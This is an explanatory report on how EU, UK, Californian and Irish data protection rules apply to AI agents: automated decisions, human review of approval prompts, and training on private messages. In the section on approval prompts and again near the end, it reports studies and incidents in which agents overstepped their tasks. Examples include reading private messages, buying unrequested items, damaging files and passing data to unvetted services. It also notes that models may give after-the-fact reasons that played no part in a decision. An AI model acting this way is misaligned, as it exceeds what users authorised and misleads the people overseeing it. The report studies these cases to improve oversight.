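Both regulators think agents could also improve privacy. The AEPD focuses mostly on how organisations could use them. An agent could monitor the contracts and terms of dozens of suppliers and alert the firm when one wants to use data in a new way. Agents could also handle sensitive files without showing them to staff, or remove details that might bias a person making a decision. The AEPD urges organisations to look for these opportunities from the start, and regards an agent used in this way as a privacy-enhancing technology.

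The ICO's *Innovation opportunities* also includes tools for organisations, such as agents that find the data needed to answer an access request. It warns that these agents could invent information, so the person who made the request might receive false facts about themselves. The ICO is also interested in agents that work for individuals. One could compare a website's cookie policy with the user's preferences, which would help the two in five UK adults who told the ICO's researchers that they never read such policies or settings. Another could compare contract offers on the user's device, without revealing personal details to the companies making the offers.

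A cookie agent would come close to giving consent on somebody's behalf, which the AEPD warns about. The two positions are compatible if the agent refuses tracking by default and asks the user before accepting anything. Letting it accept whatever it predicts the user would want is much riskier, especially if it learned those preferences by watching her browse. It would then need a detailed profile of her, which is the kind of profile it is meant to prevent. Running the agent on her own device would reduce that risk.

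Neither regulator presents evidence that such tools already work reliably. The ICO says it would welcome ways to evaluate whether an agent complies with data protection law, both in how an organisation has set it up and in what it does or recommends. Until such tests are available, a firm that uses an agent to check its suppliers' terms should also have somebody read a sample of the contracts.

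## Automated decisions and human oversight in EU, UK and Californian law

The Spanish and British regulators' advice on memory, logs and recipients applies whenever an agent handles personal data. Stricter rules apply when a machine makes an important decision about somebody without real human involvement. The EU, the UK and California all have such rules and have been rewriting them. Developers often add a prompt asking the user to approve each of an agent's actions. Whether this counts as human involvement depends largely on what the user does before clicking, which several studies examined in 2026.

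### The test in Article 22

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A decision has a legal effect if it changes somebody's rights, such as by cancelling a contract or refusing a benefit granted by law. Similar significance is harder to define. The AEPD uses criteria that European regulators adopted in 2017, under which a decision qualifies if it could significantly affect a person's circumstances, behaviour or choices, have a prolonged or permanent impact or, in the most extreme cases, exclude or discriminate against people.

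A controller may make such a decision automatically only if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. It must also tell people that it makes automated decisions, and give them meaningful information about the logic and the likely consequences. If the decision uses special category data, such as medical records, the controller needs explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest, rather than just a contract.

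### An events digest and a rejected claim

The AEPD gives an example of an agent that falls outside Article 22. The agent finds events online, summarises them in light of the company's goals, and sends each employee the ones that match their declared interests. If it chooses badly, an employee may miss a trade fair. Article 22 could apply if the company let the same agent decide who attends a course that employees need for promotion.

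Suppose Ines breaks her wrist in Hamburg and claims 4,000 euros from her travel insurer. The insurer's LLM agent reads the policy and the hospital bill, concludes that the policy doesn't cover the accident, and sends her a refusal that no employee has seen. The refusal denies her money the insurer may owe her under the contract and leaves her with a large bill, so it very probably meets the test.

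The insurer could argue that automation is necessary for the contract, but showing that an agent is cheaper than a claims handler would not be enough. Even if the argument succeeded, the insurer would also need Ines's explicit consent or a suitable law, because the hospital bill contains health data. The simplest solution is to have a handler examine every refusal before it goes out. Letting the agent pay straightforward claims is much less risky, although Article 22 doesn't expressly exempt decisions in a person's favour.

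A human handler at the end of a delegation chain may not prevent an earlier step from counting as an automated decision. In the 2023 SCHUFA case, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency's score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. If Ines's insurer gets a fraud score from another company's agent, and the insurer's handlers refuse nearly every claim with a high score, the scoring company may legally be the one making the decision.

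The Dutch data protection authority has fined Uber about EUR 825 million under Article 22, according to the EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* (October 2026). Uber's systems automatically suspended drivers' accounts when they flagged suspected fraud or when customer ratings fell too low. Drivers whose ratings stayed low lost their accounts permanently. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and covers incidents between 2018 and 2022. Uber has stopped the practice and has appealed, so the courts may still reduce or cancel the fine. The authority treated even temporary suspensions as unlawful automated decisions, because drivers could not earn income from Uber during them. An agent that only freezes an account until somebody can review it could therefore fall under Article 22.

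### The UK now permits more automated decisions

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D. The new articles took effect on 5 February 2026 and don't apply to earlier decisions, according to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. The ICO describes this as a change from a prohibition with exceptions to "a right of challenge with safeguards", as quoted by the legal blog Inside Privacy.

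When a controller makes a significant decision about someone without meaningful human involvement, the new articles require it to give the person information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. A controller can now automate most significant decisions if it provides these safeguards and has a lawful basis. That basis can't be "recognised legitimate interests", a list of purposes, such as preventing crime, that Parliament approved in advance.

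The old restrictions largely survive for special category data. A British insurer would need Ines's explicit consent, or a contractual or legal ground combined with a substantial public interest, before its agent could refuse her medical claim on its own. For a lost suitcase claim involving no sensitive data, the insurer could let the agent refuse as long as it offered the four safeguards. An EU insurer would still need one of Article 22's exceptions.

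Article 22A also says that a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful, subject to Parliament's approval. The ICO published draft guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), on 31 March. The law firm Wiggin reports that the draft defines "decision" broadly, which makes it harder to argue that an agent only carried out a step in a process.

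The ICO had still not published its final guidance in mid-November, when its *AdTech 3.0* (2026) described its products on AI and automated decisions as "forthcoming". It was also collecting evidence on agents from 8 October to 20 November, and automated decisions were one of the six themes. The answers will inform a statutory code that the ICO will take into account when it enforces the law (Rijo, 2026, *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*). British designers therefore have to comply with binding articles while the regulator's interpretation of them is still a draft.

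### What the EU's Digital Omnibus changes

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed two packages of amendments under the name Digital Omnibus. The package amending the AI Act is now law, but the one that would amend the GDPR is not.

The Commission wants to reword Article 22 as a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. Its text would also let a company rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision, which would make it easier for Ines's insurer to argue necessity. As of 1 July 2026, the GDPR package still had to go through the legislative process (Addleshaw Goddard, 2026). The member states' governments agreed their negotiating position in October, but they and the European Parliament must both approve a final text. Until they do, the present Article 22 applies.

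Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports that the AI package became Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which the Official Journal published on 24 July. It entered into force three days later. Its main effect on agents is to delay the rules for high-risk AI systems, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Leaseurope, a trade association for the leasing industry, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in products. Slovenia's regulator, AKOS, confirms in *Digital Omnibus Package on Artificial Intelligence adopted* that the Act still bases duties on risk.

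### When the AI Act's oversight and logging duties reach an agent

The AI Act has no category for agents. Its human oversight and logging duties apply to high-risk systems, and a stand-alone system is high-risk if its intended purpose appears in Annex III. The listed uses include employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). A system with a listed use can be exempt from high-risk status if it performs only a narrow or preparatory task, but not if it profiles people.

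The events agent is clearly not high-risk, whereas an agent that ranks job applicants clearly is. Ines's claim is less obvious because Annex III covers pricing and risk assessment in life and health insurance, and public authorities' decisions about benefits, but doesn't mention ordinary insurance claims. The insurer's agent could therefore be subject to Article 22 of the GDPR without being high-risk under the AI Act.

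For a high-risk agent, the Act divides duties between the provider, which develops the agent or sells it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. Under Articles 12 and 14, the provider must build in automatic logging and design the agent so that people can oversee it while it runs. These overseers must be able to understand the agent's limits, interpret and override its output, stop it, and remain aware that people tend to trust machines too much. Under Article 26, the deployer must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. It must also keep the logs it controls for at least six months and tell people that it uses the agent to make, or help make, decisions about them.

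A general-purpose agent is difficult to classify because its intended purpose may be almost anything. Suppose that a manager at Ines's firm asks the travel assistant to rank three applicants for a job. The assistant can do it, although nobody bought it for recruitment. The Act's text leaves room for two views of who is responsible:

- The provider's documents settle the purpose. If they exclude recruitment, the assistant was not high-risk when the firm bought it. By using it for recruitment, the firm has changed its purpose and takes on the provider's duties under Article 25.
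- The provider has already included recruitment if it advertises an assistant for any office task. The Act's definition of intended purpose covers promotional material as well as instructions, so a line in the terms of use can't undo a much broader sales pitch.

The first view fits a provider that clearly excludes recruitment and makes its agent decline such requests. The second is more convincing if the provider advertises its agent for any use and does nothing to prevent the risky ones. It also avoids the odd result that a manager at an engineering firm could, by typing one sentence, oblige the firm to produce technical documentation for a system it can't inspect. Until regulators or courts settle the question, a firm can reduce its exposure by blocking these tasks in the agent's settings, since a written policy doesn't prevent a manager from requesting them.

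### California's rules from January 2027

California regulates "automated decisionmaking technology" (ADMT). The California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA) adopted its regulations in July 2025, and the state's Office of Administrative Law approved them on 22 September (CPPA, *CCPA Updates, Cybersecurity Audits, Risk Assessments, Automated Decisionmaking Technology*). They took effect on 1 January 2026, but businesses that already use ADMT for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the ADMT requirements (CPPA, *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy*, 2025).

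Significant decisions are those that provide or deny financial or lending services, housing, education, employment or healthcare. The final list leaves out insurance, so Ines's claim might fall outside it. An agent that rejected her job application would be covered if it replaced, or substantially replaced, human decision-making.

From 2027, a business must tell people about its use of ADMT for these decisions and let them opt out, as the law firm Baker McKenzie explains. People can also ask how the technology reached an outcome about them. In many cases, a business can offer an appeal to a qualified human reviewer instead of an opt-out. A business that offers an opt-out needs another way to decide, so an employer that recruits entirely through an agent would have to build a second process.

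### What a designer has to build

The table compares the four sets of rules for a decision that each of them covers.

| Feature | GDPR, Article 22 | UK, Articles 22A–22D | California | AI Act, high-risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Notice** | That decisions are automated, and the likely consequences | Information about the decisions taken | Before the business uses ADMT | That the system helps to decide |
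| **Opt-out** | No general opt-out, but automation needs an exception | No general opt-out | Yes, with exceptions | No |
| **Explanation** | The logic involved | Enough to understand and challenge the decision | How the technology reached the outcome, on request | The system's role in the decision, on request |
| **Contest** | Yes, with a chance to state a view | Yes, with a chance to make representations | Through an appeal, where it replaces the opt-out | No separate right |
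| **Human intervention** | On request | On request | In an appeal | While the system is running |
| **Records** | Enough to show compliance | Enough to show compliance | A risk assessment | Automatic logs |

If someone asks a language model weeks later why it refused Ines's claim, the model may give a plausible reason that played no part in the refusal. The insurer should therefore record the policy clause and the facts the agent relied on as soon as the decision is made. A person who reviews the case later will need the same record.

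For people to contest an agent's decision, they need an address for complaints, and the agent must be able to suspend the decision's consequences, such as a payment demand, and pass the case to a person. In a chain of agents, an insurer that reverses a refusal, for example, must also be able to send the correction to every company that received the original refusal.

### What counts as human involvement

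A business can avoid most of the rules on automated decisions by giving a person a meaningful role in the decisions. Regulators have tried to ensure that merely adding an approval button does not qualify.

| Regime | What the reviewer needs | What falls short |
|---|---|---|
| EU regulators' guidance | Authority and competence to go against the recommendation | Routinely applying the recommendation |
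| ICO | Real influence before the decision takes effect, with authority, discretion and competence | Rubber-stamping, or human involvement only in the system's design |
| California | Knowledge of how to use the output, a review of it and other relevant information, and authority to change the decision | Using the output without such a review |
| AI Act | An understanding of the system's limits, and the power to override or stop it | Oversight by someone without competence, training or authority |

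California's three conditions come from the regulations as quoted by the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025), which notes that the agency narrowed the definition of ADMT after broad criticism. The conditions are still demanding, because a reviewer who has the authority to change a decision but looks only at the agent's recommendation doesn't meet them.

A case study in *Meaningful human involvement*, part of the ICO's report on recruitment, shows how easily human review can fail. A tool labels candidates red, amber or green and gives a manager all of their answers. The manager is trained to review everyone but concentrates on the green candidates and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats those rejections as solely automated, even though a person clicked on each one. A green candidate in the same round may have had a proper human decision.

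Most employers the ICO dealt with believed they were using these tools to support human decisions, but the evidence indicated otherwise. Many could not consistently show how they stopped managers from relying too heavily on the scores when there were many applications. The report also cites a survey by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37% of 1,000 UK recruitment and personnel staff said they automated rejections entirely.

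### Do people read approval prompts?

Most of the evidence on agents concerns programmers, whose coding agents ask permission to run commands or change files. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 others, 107 of whom answered the questions on permissions. Of these, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them, and 20.6% approved by default. (The figures add up to more than 100%, so some people evidently chose more than one answer.) A third said they had become less careful over time. People probably overstate their own diligence, so the respondents may be less careful than they reported.

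About three quarters of the respondents said they looked more closely at an agent's requests to write or delete something or gain extra privileges. This is sensible, but it depends on the prompt making the risk clear. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had approved actions automatically. In 31, the prompt was uninformative, for example because it showed a command but not its effect on the files. These are all reports of problems, so they can't show how often approval works.

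Anthropic reports in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. This alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most of the commands are probably safe. Anthropic therefore also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, in which one prompt per session showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

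Anthropic's automated check, auto mode, blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic published the results to justify making auto mode the default, so it had an interest in human review looking poor. The testers worked in a test environment where a mistake would not harm their own projects, although they knew they were being evaluated. Still, the results are better evidence of attention than an approval rate, because the planted command had a known right answer.

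People without a software background did better in an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The 113 participants supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested, such as reading private messages or buying a 25-dollar lounge pass. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these overreaching actions. Yan's use of only 18 prompts, each describing an action in plain language, may partly explain the difference from Anthropic's result. The tasks were also very different.

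Another group in Yan's study first set rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They blocked only 39.6% of the excessive actions. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when the assistant asked about an excessive action, they approved it two times out of three. They may have assumed that their rules had already dealt with the risk, but the study doesn't establish why. The comparison is slightly weaker than a fully randomised one, because Yan assigned the last recruits only to this group.

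Participants reported a high degree of control under every design Yan tested, including the one that blocked the least. An insurer therefore can't rely on its handlers' own reports to show that they are in control.

### From a prompt to a decision

An approval prompt usually covers a narrower question than the law does. MCP recommends that a person be able to refuse a tool call. When Ines books her own hotel, that person is Ines, who should make the choice. When she makes a claim, it is the insurer's handler. A handler who approves the prompt "Send this message to the customer?" authorises an email, but the legal question is whether anyone properly considered the refusal of her claim in that email.

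The time reviewers spend also matters. Yan's participants who approved every action spent an average of 142 seconds on all 18, or about eight seconds on each. That may be enough to turn down a lounge pass, but it is not enough to read a hospital bill and an insurance policy. If handlers confirmed refusals at that speed, the insurer's records would be good evidence of rubber-stamping.

A better design would show the handler the claim, the relevant clause, the agent's reasons and any evidence against them before the refusal goes out. The handler would need enough time to review these and the authority to pay the claim. People may also review more carefully when they have fewer, larger decisions to make. Users of Anthropic's coding agent reject 39% of its proposed plans, compared with 3% of its individual permission requests, although some users may reject a plan just because they prefer a different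 one.

The insurer can also borrow the method of Anthropic's experiment and occasionally give handlers a refusal it knows to be wrong, then check whether they notice. It would have to intercept these test cases before a letter went to a customer. A regulator would learn more from the share of wrong refusals that handlers catch than from a log of approvals.

Anthropic's results also suggest that software may be better than a tired person at stopping dangerous actions, but software doesn't count as human involvement. If the insurer replaced its handlers with an automated check, it might prevent more errors, but it would still be making solely automated decisions. In the UK, it could do this for the lost suitcase if the four safeguards were in place. In the EU, it would first need an exception under Article 22. The insurer could instead use the automated check for actions such as sending a file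 outside the company, and save its handlers' attention for the refusals.

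## The Irish regulator and AI training on private messages

Even careful human review of an agent's actions does not cover how its developer later uses the data. On 4 December 2026, Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) announced that several large technology companies had planned to train AI models on data that agents and similar tools would collect from users' private messages. After the DPC objected, the companies committed not to do so.

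The DPC has unusual influence over the largest technology companies because many of them have their European headquarters in Ireland. Under the GDPR, the authority in the country where a company has its main European establishment leads on its cross-border cases.

### Why the DPC objected

The Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026) follows weeks of talks with the companies. It does not include their names, how many there were or the text of their commitments.

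One concern is that an agent connected to a mailbox can reach years of correspondence at once, whereas an ordinary chatbot receives what its user types. The DPC calls this access unprecedented and notes that it may include some of the most private information about a person.

Messages also contain other people's data. If Ines connects an assistant to her mailbox, the customer in Hamburg probably doesn't know that it can read his emails, let alone that a company might train a model on them. The DPC therefore describes such training as a serious intrusion on "users and non-users" and says it does not comply with the GDPR.

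The DPC is also concerned about special category data, such as health information. An agent may come across it in a message or in another service the user has connected, such as a fitness app.

### What the statement settles

The DPC has taken a firm position on only one use of the data.

| Use of the data | The DPC's position on 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Training on private communications | Breaks the GDPR. The companies that planned it have committed not to do it |
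| Training on special category data | Allowed only in full compliance with the GDPR. Several companies have committed not to do it, and talks continue |
| Training on other personal data | Still under assessment. Users have a right to opt out |
| Other data protection issues with agents | Still under assessment, together with other European authorities |

An email about an illness falls under both the first row and the second, so the separate commitments on special category data matter mostly for information from other sources, such as the fitness app. A company might be able to train on that information lawfully with the user's explicit consent.

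The last row could cover many issues, including how long an agent retains a message and whether it may pass the contents to another company's agent. The DPC has neither approved agents reading mail to carry out tasks nor declared it unlawful.

The DPC's statement also leaves unclear exactly what the companies have given up. It does not define training, so a company might think it could still use private messages to test a finished model. The commitments may also have geographical limits. Telecompaper's *Irish privacy watchdog secures big tech pledge to not train AI* describes them as covering the training of models in Europe, but the DPC does not specify a territory. If Ines writes to a colleague in Chicago whose agent reads the email, she can't tell from the statement whether the commitments protect what she wrote.

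### Supervision without a formal decision

The December statement shows how the DPC would probably judge a similar case, but it is not a decision from a formal inquiry. In an inquiry, the DPC would make findings about a named company and consult other European authorities on a draft decision. It could then order changes or impose a fine, and the company could challenge the decision in court. The statement doesn't bind companies that took no part in the talks, and no court has tested its reasoning. The DPC says it will take further action where necessary to uphold the commitments, but outsiders will find it hard to help because they don't know which companies to watch.

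The informal approach is much faster, though. The Dutch authority fined Uber four years after the last incident the fine covered, whereas the DPC obtained its commitments within weeks and apparently before the training took place. Acting before training is valuable because a company can delete an email from its files much more easily than it can remove the email's influence from a trained model.

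*Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026), a report the DPC published in September, describes how the regulator supervises companies. This supervision is voluntary for companies and separate from complaints and inquiries. Through it, the DPC tries to influence a product's design before the product processes anyone's data. Between 2021 and 2025, it engaged with companies on roughly 180 AI products and services, according to the Data Protection Commission's (2026) announcement of the report. Most of these engagements led to recommendations.

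The announcement lists agents among the kinds of AI the DPC has supervised, alongside language models, facial recognition and recommender systems. Woollacott (2026) reports in *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements* that the DPC expects more cases involving agents. Linkomies reports in *Ireland DPC prioritises AI and prepares to issue a report* that AI already accounts for a quarter of the DPC's dealings with controllers, and generative AI for 79% of that quarter. That makes generative AI about a fifth of the total.

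The DPC does not oppose all training on personal data. In March 2025, LinkedIn told the DPC that it planned to train generative AI on its European members' data. According to LexisNexis (2025), the DPC got LinkedIn to narrow the plan, explain it better, add safeguards for minors and offer an opt-out. The DPC did not formally approve the revised plan and continued to monitor it. LinkedIn members can learn about the training and refuse it through their accounts, but the customer in Hamburg has no account with the company behind Ines's assistant.

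In October 2026, Britain's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) also obtained voluntary promises from ten leading AI companies to improve data protection, according to *Major AI Firms Pledge Data Protection Changes Following ICO Push* (Poireault, 2026).

### Permission to read and permission to train

Suppose Ines connects her own assistant, from a large AI company, to her personal mailbox. She approves an OAuth scope that lets it read her mail, then asks when she is meeting an old friend, Jonas. The assistant finds the date in an email where Jonas also mentions his divorce and back operation.

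Her approval gives the assistant technical access to the mailbox. It may also show that she agreed to the company's use of her own data, if the company explained that use properly. But she can't consent for Jonas, so the company needs another legal basis for processing his data and would probably rely on legitimate interests. To do so, it must have a genuine interest, need the processing to serve that interest, and judge that Jonas's rights do not outweigh it. His health data need a further justification.

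The GDPR does not apply to Ines's purely personal use of her mail, but it does apply to companies that provide the means for such use. Jonas therefore has to rely on the AI company, not Ines, for protection.

Even if the company is allowed to process his email to find the date, training a model is a different purpose. Article 6(4) of the GDPR lists five factors for deciding whether a new purpose is compatible with the original one when the controller has neither consent nor a specific law that allows the reuse. The DPC has not published an analysis using these factors, but they support its conclusion.

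| Factor in Article 6(4) | Jonas's email |
|---|---|
| Link between the purposes | Weak. Finding one date does not require a better model for everybody |
| Context and relationship | He wrote to a friend and has no relationship with the AI company |
| Nature of the data | Private, and partly about his health |
| Possible consequences | A model may reproduce passages from its training data |
| Safeguards | Removing his name helps, but the story may still identify him |

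A company could reply that agents trained on real mail make fewer mistakes with it, which would benefit people like Jonas. This is a reasonable argument for better training data, but not for using his email, because the company could write artificial messages or pay volunteers to correspond with each other. Using the volunteers' existing mailboxes would raise the same problem with their correspondents.

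The AI company would also have to tell Jonas about the training. The DPC insists that explaining afterwards does not make up for failing to inform people beforehand, and Woollacott reports that transparency problems arose in 72% of its supervision decisions. The ICO calls it "invisible processing" when people don't know that an organisation is using their data and so can't exercise their rights. To avoid this, the company could write to everyone in Ines's mailbox, but that would be an odd and intrusive use of their addresses. A general notice on its website would be easier, but Jonas has no reason to look for it. An opt-out in Ines's settings gives Jonas no choice of his own.

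Ines's firm can deal with training in its contract with the assistant's supplier. The contract should explicitly forbid the supplier to use messages, summaries or logs to train models for its own benefit. The firm can't rely on the December commitments instead, because it doesn't know whether its supplier made one.

### What the protocols carry about purpose

Neither MCP's scopes nor A2A's standard messages include a purpose, and a note in the optional metadata would not bind the recipient.

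A purpose field would help most when data pass from one company to another, because the recipient could no longer claim that it didn't know the limit. But training usually takes place after the exchange has ended. Once the mail server has delivered Jonas's email, the AI company can copy it into a training set without sending another protocol message, so the server's log would look the same whether or not the email was used for training. And if one company runs both the mailbox and the agent, the data may never pass through an outside protocol.

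Several published proposals, including the Agent Identity Protocol with its required statement of purpose, would attach tighter limits to an agent's authority. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, divide authority into four sets:

- **Data access:** what the agent may retrieve.
- **Inference rights:** what it may work out from the data.
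- **Tool rights:** which tools it may use.
- **Action rights:** what it may do.

They point out that ordinary access control covers only the first, and they propose "action control" to check the other three when the agent acts. Ines's assistant could then read Jonas's email to find the date but could not draw conclusions about his health or forward the message.

Training is not one of the four sets, so a developer would have to add it separately. The check would also have to run later, when someone assembles the training data after the agent has finished its work. The developer could label each stored item with its source and permitted purposes, and make the training software reject anything from a private message. The label would have to stay attached when the agent summarised the email. The company controls both the labels and the training software, so the check would work only if the company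 wanted it to. An outside auditor could inspect both.

A mail provider could also require companies to agree by contract not to train AI on its users' messages before they can access mailboxes. The contract would not technically prevent training, but the provider could cut off a company that broke it.

### The case for a mismatch

Mark Fenwick and Timo Minssen, both professors, and Paulius Jurcys, a lawyer at the online marketplace Vinted, argue in *When 'Agentic AI' Meets Data Protection Laws* (National Law Review, 2026) that problems like these show a deeper conflict between agents and data protection law. In their view, the GDPR assumes that a controller decides in advance what data to collect, how to use it and when to delete it, but an agent with an open-ended goal chooses its own steps, so nobody can know in advance what it will do.

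One of their examples is a web-browsing agent told to "map regional market sentiment". The agent chooses which sites and forums to read as it works, so the controller can't know beforehand whether it will collect personal data. Any purpose the controller states at the start risks becoming a legal fiction.

Their other main example is an agent that puts data it already has to new uses. The agent is connected to a fitness tracker, and it starts by counting steps and later infers that its user has burnout or a heart condition. The GDPR may treat this inference as further processing for a new purpose, which would call for the compatibility test in Article 6(4). Fenwick and colleagues argue that an agent cannot stop halfway through its reasoning to carry out that test.

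They also doubt that the law can keep separating personal from non-personal data, because an agent can combine apparently anonymous details to learn about someone. They consider strict data minimisation unworkable if society wants the full benefit of these systems.

The companies' training plans, however, are poor evidence for the mismatch argument. The companies, not an agent, planned in advance to train a model with Jonas's email, so they could have stated and assessed the purpose, and the DPC could object before training began. Purpose limitation worked here much as intended. The argument is stronger for the inferred heart condition, where the new use emerges while the agent is running. The DPC will have to deal with cases like that in its work on agents beyond training.

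### The reply that existing law applies

The regulators hold organisations responsible for an agent's unexpected behaviour. The ICO accepts that a developer may not fully control what an agent does, but says organisations still decide whether to use it and how much risk to accept. According to Linklaters' *Agentic AI and data protection guidance from the Spanish AEPD*, the AEPD warns of an "illusion of reliability" when an agent seems efficient and consistent but nobody properly understands its behaviour.

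According to Fenwick and colleagues, defenders of current law think a controller can satisfy purpose limitation by stating a broad objective at the start. The ICO, however, rejects overly broad purposes and expects a specified purpose for each stage of processing, including development. Under this approach, "finding dates in Ines's mail" and "improving our models" are separate purposes, and the controller has to justify each one.

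Ana Beduschi of the University of Exeter also rejects the idea that agents have made the GDPR obsolete. In the university's *Agentic AI tests the limits of data protection law, study finds*, she describes agents as sophisticated tools, not controllers, but concedes that the law is becoming harder to apply. For example, deleting someone's original record may not remove its influence on an agent that keeps adapting. She recommends that as agents become more autonomous, organisations move from involving humans in individual steps to continuously overseeing the whole system, with the power to adjust or stop it.

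The law firm Bristows takes a middle position. Its *Spotlight on agentic AI* notes that a controller has to settle its legal basis, inform people and complete any impact assessment before processing starts. If it can't do this for everything an agent might decide to do, it may have to restrict the agent. This partly answers the point about Article 6(4), because an agent doesn't need to make a legal assessment while it works if its controller has already approved certain uses and the software blocks the rest.

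Such a limit is easy to enforce when the new use requires a tool call. The fitness agent can't send heart data to an insurer if it has no tool for contacting one. Stopping it from inferring a heart condition is much harder, because the inference happens inside the model. The controller could give the agent only step counts and withhold the pulse readings, but then the agent couldn't warn the user of a real problem. Fenwick and colleagues are right that minimisation can make agents less useful, but that is an argument for changing the law and doesn't show that companies can't follow it.

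Both sides agree that a privacy policy and an occasional audit are not enough. *Engineering GDPR compliance in the age of agentic AI*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes a scheduling agent that passed data to summarisation and translation services nobody had vetted. The agent probably also sent data abroad and left new files behind after the task. A yearly audit might find this months later, but checking each disclosure could have prevented it. Fenwick and colleagues also call for controls that work while an agent is running.

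They would also like agents to process data locally where possible. If Ines's assistant ran entirely on her laptop and kept its records there, the AI company would never receive Jonas's email and so couldn't train on it. This would protect the email better than a promise would, but a laptop can't run the most powerful models, and the email could still leave the laptop if the assistant passed the text to an outside tool.
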